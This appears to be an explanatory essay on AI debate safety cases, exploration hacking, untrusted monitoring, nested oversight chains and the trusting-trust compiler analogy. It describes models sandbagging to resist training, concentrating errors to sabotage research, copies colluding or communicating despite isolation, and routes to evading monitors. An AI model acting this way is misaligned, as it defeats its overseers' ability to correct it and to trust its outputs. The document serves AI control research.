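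Suppose debate works so well that a model loses whenever it gives a wrong answer. A model that wants to help its developers will learn to answer correctly, and so will a model with other goals that wants to get through training unchanged. Both earn the same reward, so training does not favour one over the other. If developers thought beforehand that there was a one-in-ten chance of hidden goals, a perfect record gives them no reason to change that estimate.

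Training a successor on the answers leaves the same gap, because correct answers teach it what to say about certain questions but not what to do when it acts alone and nobody judges the result. The experiments on subliminal learning suggest that the successor may also pick up unwanted traits from text that is correct in every detail.

A model can also mislead people without giving a wrong answer. Buhl and colleagues point out that an accurate but subtly misleading research paper could pass a debate about whether it contains false claims. Debating the model's individual actions while it does the research reduces this risk, but they think developers may need other methods too.

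Reliable answers would still be valuable. Developers could check an untrusted model's alignment research and use it to build a safer successor.

### The debate safety case

The safety case by Buhl and colleagues is the fullest attempt to show how debate could make such research safe. It concerns the isolated AI research agent from their low-stakes example, whose tasks would take people roughly 5 to 15 days. The argument has four main claims:

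1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, in which neither could do much better by changing its strategy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Further training during use keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. With that error rate, the system cannot cause unacceptable harm in the setting where developers use it.

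Developers cannot test the second claim against known answers, because they would use debate mainly where they have none. Buhl and colleagues instead compare debate with an imaginary process, M, which follows every possible argument and counterargument to its end and asks a simulated human judge about each one. M would take far too much computation to run, so developers would need a proof that debate gives nearly the same answers. They would also need reasons to believe that M's answers are true.

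M's answers can only be as good as the human judgements behind them. Random mistakes should average out during training, but debaters could learn to exploit mistakes that judges make consistently. Developers could measure how well people judge debates about mathematics, where the right answers are known, but the same people might do worse on questions that nobody can check. Buhl and colleagues expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case. Their suggestions include letting debaters block the kinds of claims that people tend to get wrong.

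The fourth claim allows for some errors. The low-stakes bound on total loss, ρk√T, assumed a perfect training objective. If the system still makes errors at a rate of ε′, the bound becomes

ρk√T + ρε′T,

ignoring constant factors. The second term grows in proportion to the number of decisions T, so further training no longer pushes the bound on the average loss per decision towards zero. With ε′ = 1% and a million decisions, this term allows as much damage as 10,000 of the worst possible single decisions. The datacentre therefore has to limit the harm that any one decision can do.

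Buhl and colleagues would also estimate how many bad actions the agent needs to sabotage its research, and show that it is unlikely to take that many before the developers reset the datacentre. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, 1% of them are bad on average, and sabotage needs 30 bad actions. If the errors were independent, the chance of 30 or more in one run would be less than one in a million.

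A misaligned agent could concentrate its errors in a single run. Over 100 runs of 1,000 actions each, an average error rate of 1% allows 1,000 bad actions, enough to fill one run. Buhl and colleagues warn that their argument fails if separate runs can coordinate, and that copies of the same system might do so without communicating.

Even if all four claims held, the system might not be aligned. Buhl and colleagues list the step from honesty to alignment as an open problem. They think a proof of a low error rate should, in practice, make people considerably more confident that the system is fully aligned. That hope is reasonable, but their four claims do not establish it.

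### Exploration hacking

Buhl and colleagues see exploration hacking, in which a model holds back its best strategies, as the main threat to the first claim. This is possible because reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts and makes the more successful ones more likely.

If a debater uses a strong counterargument in one attempt out of 20, a batch of 16 attempts will contain it at least once about 56% of the time, so training will soon find it. If the debater uses it only once in 100,000 attempts, it will appear in about one batch in 6,250. The debaters could then seem to have reached an equilibrium when they have only avoided their best arguments.

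Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, tested whether a model could resist training by performing badly. They prepared versions of an open model with 14 billion parameters to do badly on chosen tasks, then tried to recover the hidden ability with reinforcement learning. One version passed about 65% of programming tests under normal conditions and about 20% under conditions where they had taught it to underperform. Reinforcement learning left the lower score roughly unchanged, but it recovered much of the ability of a version with weaker preparation.

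Several countermeasures worked against models that were deliberately holding back. Another model could distinguish them from genuinely weak models by reading only their final answers. Small random changes to a model's weights temporarily improved its performance on the tasks where it was holding back, which revealed the hidden ability. Training a model directly on good examples restored its hidden programming ability in about 100 steps. Resisting training was also harder when the reward gave partial credit, such as for a program that passed only some of its tests.

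These results are encouraging, but the models were easy cases because they reasoned openly about underperforming. Training on good examples is also hard to apply to debate, since developers would use debate on questions for which they have no good examples. Jang and colleagues suggest using examples from weaker trusted models or from easier tasks. They restored the programming ability with examples from a smaller model, but first selected the examples that performed well, which is easier to do for code than for an open research question.

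Jang and colleagues also looked for exploration hacking in frontier models that they had not prepared. The models rarely did it when a prompt told them only that they were in training. In another test, 12 models found files describing their supposed training. A judge model classified 23.3% of responses as exploration hacking when the files gave the most information and 17.9% when they gave the least. Many models reasoned about the training without acting on it. Jang and colleagues conclude that current models do not hack exploration spontaneously. The second test suggests that this conclusion is slightly too strong, but it could not show whether the models would have kept up the behaviour, because nobody was really training them.

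Buhl and colleagues have some early ideas for detecting exploration hacking in debate. One is to stop training Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward does not fall much, she was probably already playing close to her best. But the test would give the same result if Bob avoided his strongest attacks. Another idea requires a trusted model. Developers would sample many answers from it and use the best ones to estimate how much reward a debater ought to be able to find.

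### How the four claims have fared since 2025

The evidence for the first claim is mixed. Kenton and colleagues trained debaters that became more accurate and stopped following an instruction to give wrong answers, while Guan and Hou's much smaller debaters settled into uninformative strategies. Jang and colleagues showed that exploration hacking can work in principle, and that people can detect simple forms of it.

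The second claim has gained the most support. When Buhl and colleagues wrote their safety case, the prover-estimator protocol was still unpublished. That protocol now has a corrected proof, and Li and colleagues' October 2026 protocol has a stronger guarantee, which applies to each question separately. A limit on average errors would let a misaligned model save its errors for the questions that matter most. The October guarantee rules this out if Bob follows the protocol, Alice's arguments meet its conditions and people answer the final questions correctly.

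The evidence on judges is less encouraging. People in Carro and colleagues' experiments were still often wrong after reading a debate, and long critiques swayed Kenton and colleagues' model judge. The proofs do not address these weaknesses in judges.

The third claim depends on the first two, because developers would continue the same training while using the system. Kenton and colleagues found that debate kept accuracy near its peak during long training, which gives the third claim some support.

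In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated sent each other messages. This weakens the fourth claim somewhat, because it shows that developers can be wrong about whether their systems are isolated. However, those agents were not in the kind of offline datacentre that Buhl and colleagues propose.

### Assumptions in place of trust

The table compares what the schemes rely on. "Yes" means a scheme generally needs the condition, and "helps" means the scheme works better with it.

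| Condition | Debate | Cross-examination | Untrusted monitoring | Peer prediction | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge answers correctly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The models have a real conflict of interest | Yes, unless one is honest | Only as part of a debate | Helps | No | No |
| Copies cannot communicate | No | Yes | Helps | Yes | Yes, outside the paraphrased text |
| At least one party is honest | Yes, unless their interests conflict | No | Yes, unless audits are enough | Usually a majority | Yes, the paraphraser |
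| Errors are independent | Helps | Helps | Helps | Yes | No |
| People check a sample | Helps | Helps | Yes | Helps | Helps |
| The software works as intended | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In debate, people don't have to trust either model, but they have to assume that each wants to win. They can read the reward code to confirm that one side's gain is the other's loss, but they can't inspect the models' goals this way. Tests in which researchers tell two debaters to cooperate show how training affects their response to that instruction, but a pair that would cooperate only to hide an important flaw could pass every such test. Replacing Bob with a sampling program would remove the assumption that both models want to win, but people would still have to trust the agreed rule and the final human answer.

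Cross-examination relies on separation between the models, which is easier to test. Developers can remove network connections, plant messages and see whether they arrive. These tests can miss an unknown channel, but engineers can close any channel they find. Even with perfect separation, the judge usually needs some facts that the models cannot invent.

In untrusted monitoring, random audits let people rely partly on calculation instead of trust in the reviewer. They still have to assume that the model cannot predict which items they will check, and that they will recognise a bad item when they see one. They can estimate how often they recognise bad items by mixing in work with known flaws, but this estimate will be too high if the model can hide its flaws better than the people who planted the known ones.

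Peer prediction replaces trust in a judge with the assumption that models do not share superficial habits. Researchers can measure shared errors on questions with known answers, but this gives little evidence about errors that models choose to make together, or about shared errors on subjects where nobody knows the answers.

A developer that doubts its paraphraser could instead use a formatting program, whose code people can read in full. Such a program removes only layout signals, so the developer either accepts a smaller benefit or goes back to relying on a model.

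### The reliability of a chain

These assumptions become more demanding in a chain of supervision. If each link has a 95% chance of preserving reliability and failures are independent, a chain of five links has about a 77% chance of holding (0.95⁵). A chain of 14 links is more likely to fail than to hold.

The 95% figure applies only when the first supervisor in the chain is sound, because a misaligned one could pass its goals on to every later model. If the first supervisor had a 50% chance of being sound, and the chain always failed when it was not, the chain would hold about 39% of the time.

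Misalignment in the first model also removes the chance that later models will correct it. If each of the four later models had an independent 50% chance of noticing and repairing an inherited fault, the fault would survive all four only about 6% of the time. If they had all inherited the goal of protecting the fault, it would survive every time.

Dependence between links does not always make the chain less reliable. If the five links could only fail together, and did so 5% of the time, the chain would hold 95% of the time instead of 77%. But the later links would then offer no protection if the first one failed. Reliability could also improve along a chain that starts well, because a more capable model may be better at finding situations where its successor would behave badly.

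Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied chains in which a trusted model supervises a stronger one, which then counts as trusted and supervises the next. They call this nested scalable oversight. They estimated its chances from four games between a supervisor and an opponent trying to defeat it. They gave models Elo ratings, which were originally a way to rank chess players. If the supervisor has a rating of G in a game and its opponent a rating of H, the supervisor wins with probability

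1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

A chain succeeds only if the supervisor wins at every step, so Engels and colleagues multiply the probabilities of winning each step. Adding an intermediate model makes each step smaller, but it also adds another chance to fail.

Suppose that models improve at the same rate in both roles, supervising and being supervised, and that neither role has an advantage when the models are equally capable. If the final model is 400 Elo points stronger than the first supervisor, supervising it in one step works about 9% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each step works about 24% of the time, and both work only about 6% of the time.

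Now suppose the total gap is 1,200 points, but the supervisor has an 800-point advantage over an equally capable opponent. A single step still works about 9% of the time. With five steps, each works about 96% of the time, and the whole chain works about 82% of the time. Long chains therefore help when supervising is much easier than escaping supervision and the steps fail independently.

For a gap of 400 points in general ability, Engels and colleagues estimated the following success rates, using the best number of steps for each game:

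| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, in which players try to identify a hidden opponent | 13.5% |
| Finding deliberately hidden flaws in code | 10.0% |
| A simulated attempt by an AI to escape | 9.4% |

The result for debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time. Success rates generally fell as the gap grew.

The games are too simple for these figures to predict how real supervision would go. The researchers told the models to deceive, and their version of debate assumed that both debaters would try to win. They also studied each step separately, and acknowledge that errors could compound or shrink if real steps depend on each other.

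### A compiler that checks another compiler

Computer security has a well-known example of a fault that passes along a chain. A compiler translates human-readable source code into the machine code that a computer runs. Developers often use an existing compiler to build its next version.

*Countering "Trusting Trust"*, on Schneier on Security, describes how an attacker can change a compiler so that it adds malicious code to certain programs, including new versions of itself. The source code can be clean, so people who inspect it will find nothing. Unix co-creator Ken Thompson made this attack famous in his 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, where he suggested that it may be more important to trust the people who wrote the software than any statement that it is free of hidden code.

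Wheeler, in *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, describes a defence that uses a second compiler:

1. Take the source code of the suspect compiler's parent (the compiler that built it) and compile it with the second compiler. The resulting program may have different machine code from the original parent, but it should behave as the parent's source code specifies.
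2. Use this program to compile the suspect compiler's source code.
3. Compare the result with the suspect compiler's machine code, bit by bit.

If the two executables match and certain assumptions hold, the suspect compiler's machine code corresponds to its source code. One assumption is that the parent compiler always produces the same output from the same input.

Wheeler notes that the second compiler could even be malicious, as long as nothing malicious in it affects this test. To escape detection, an attacker would have to subvert both compilers in matching ways. This is difficult because the defender can choose the second compiler after the attack, or write a new one. Wheeler demonstrated the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and one that had been deliberately corrupted.

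If a compiler passes the test, people can rely on its source code to find out what it does, but it may still do harm. Wheeler gives the example of a 2016 Microsoft compiler that quietly added data-collection calls to people's programs. His method would not usually detect this.

A second AI model could also be a useful check without being trustworthy in general, if it had no reason to protect the first model and did not share its blind spots. This independence is harder to get with models than with compilers, because frontier models make many of the same errors and a defender cannot easily build a new one. Models' answers are also harder to compare, because Wheeler's method has an exact correct result, while two honest models may disagree about whether a design is safe, and two that agree may both be wrong. Refereed delegation is closer to Wheeler's method, because every step of the computation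 follows an exact rule.

AI models also have no equivalent of clean source code. Once a compiler passes Wheeler's test, people can read its source code to see what it is supposed to do. Developers can read the program that trained a model, but they cannot tell from it what goals the model learned.

### Whether the trusted link has only moved

In *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), a mailing-list discussion with Wheeler, Evron objected that the problem extends beyond compilers, until people have to take something on blind faith. Wheeler replied that "compiler" can be defined broadly enough to include many of the other components. He accepts that diverse double-compiling is much harder to apply to hardware, because chips are harder to compare than files. He thinks people cannot avoid trusting others, so the aim should be to make that trust independently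 verifiable.

Evron's objection, that a scheme only changes what has to be trusted, could apply to every scheme in the table. Debate requires trust in the judge and the models' incentives, cross-examination in the barrier between copies, and untrusted monitoring in the people who carry out the audits.

The strongest opposing case is Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which argues that a group of systems can be trustworthy even if none of its members is. Models would compete to propose plans, and people would choose among the plans with help from competing critics. Specialised agents would then carry out the chosen plan in small steps while other systems monitored the agents.

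Drexler considers an aligned superintelligence unnecessary for safety, and also insufficient, since people could still build something dangerous through malice or incompetence. His proposal depends more on reliable answers than on aligned models, so hidden goals would matter less as long as people made the decisions and the agents had narrow tasks. Hidden goals would matter more if developers used the answers to train a successor and then gave it more freedom to act. Drexler still thinks alignment research is very important, partly because better-aligned systems are more useful.

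His argument also assumes that developers can control what information each system receives, in training and in use. He expects to build on whatever partial alignment individual systems have, too. The objection is therefore right that some trust remains, but replacing one trusted assumption with another can still help if the new one is easier to test. An engineer can disconnect two computers and check that no message gets through, while nobody has a comparable test for a model's goals.

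That advantage shrinks when models write the software that keeps them apart. This could easily happen at a company like Anthropic, where Claude already writes most of the code. If an untrusted model writes any of the programs that isolate its copies, choose which items people audit or record the results, the scheme again depends on trusting that model. Developers could avoid this by keeping those programs small enough for people to write and read.
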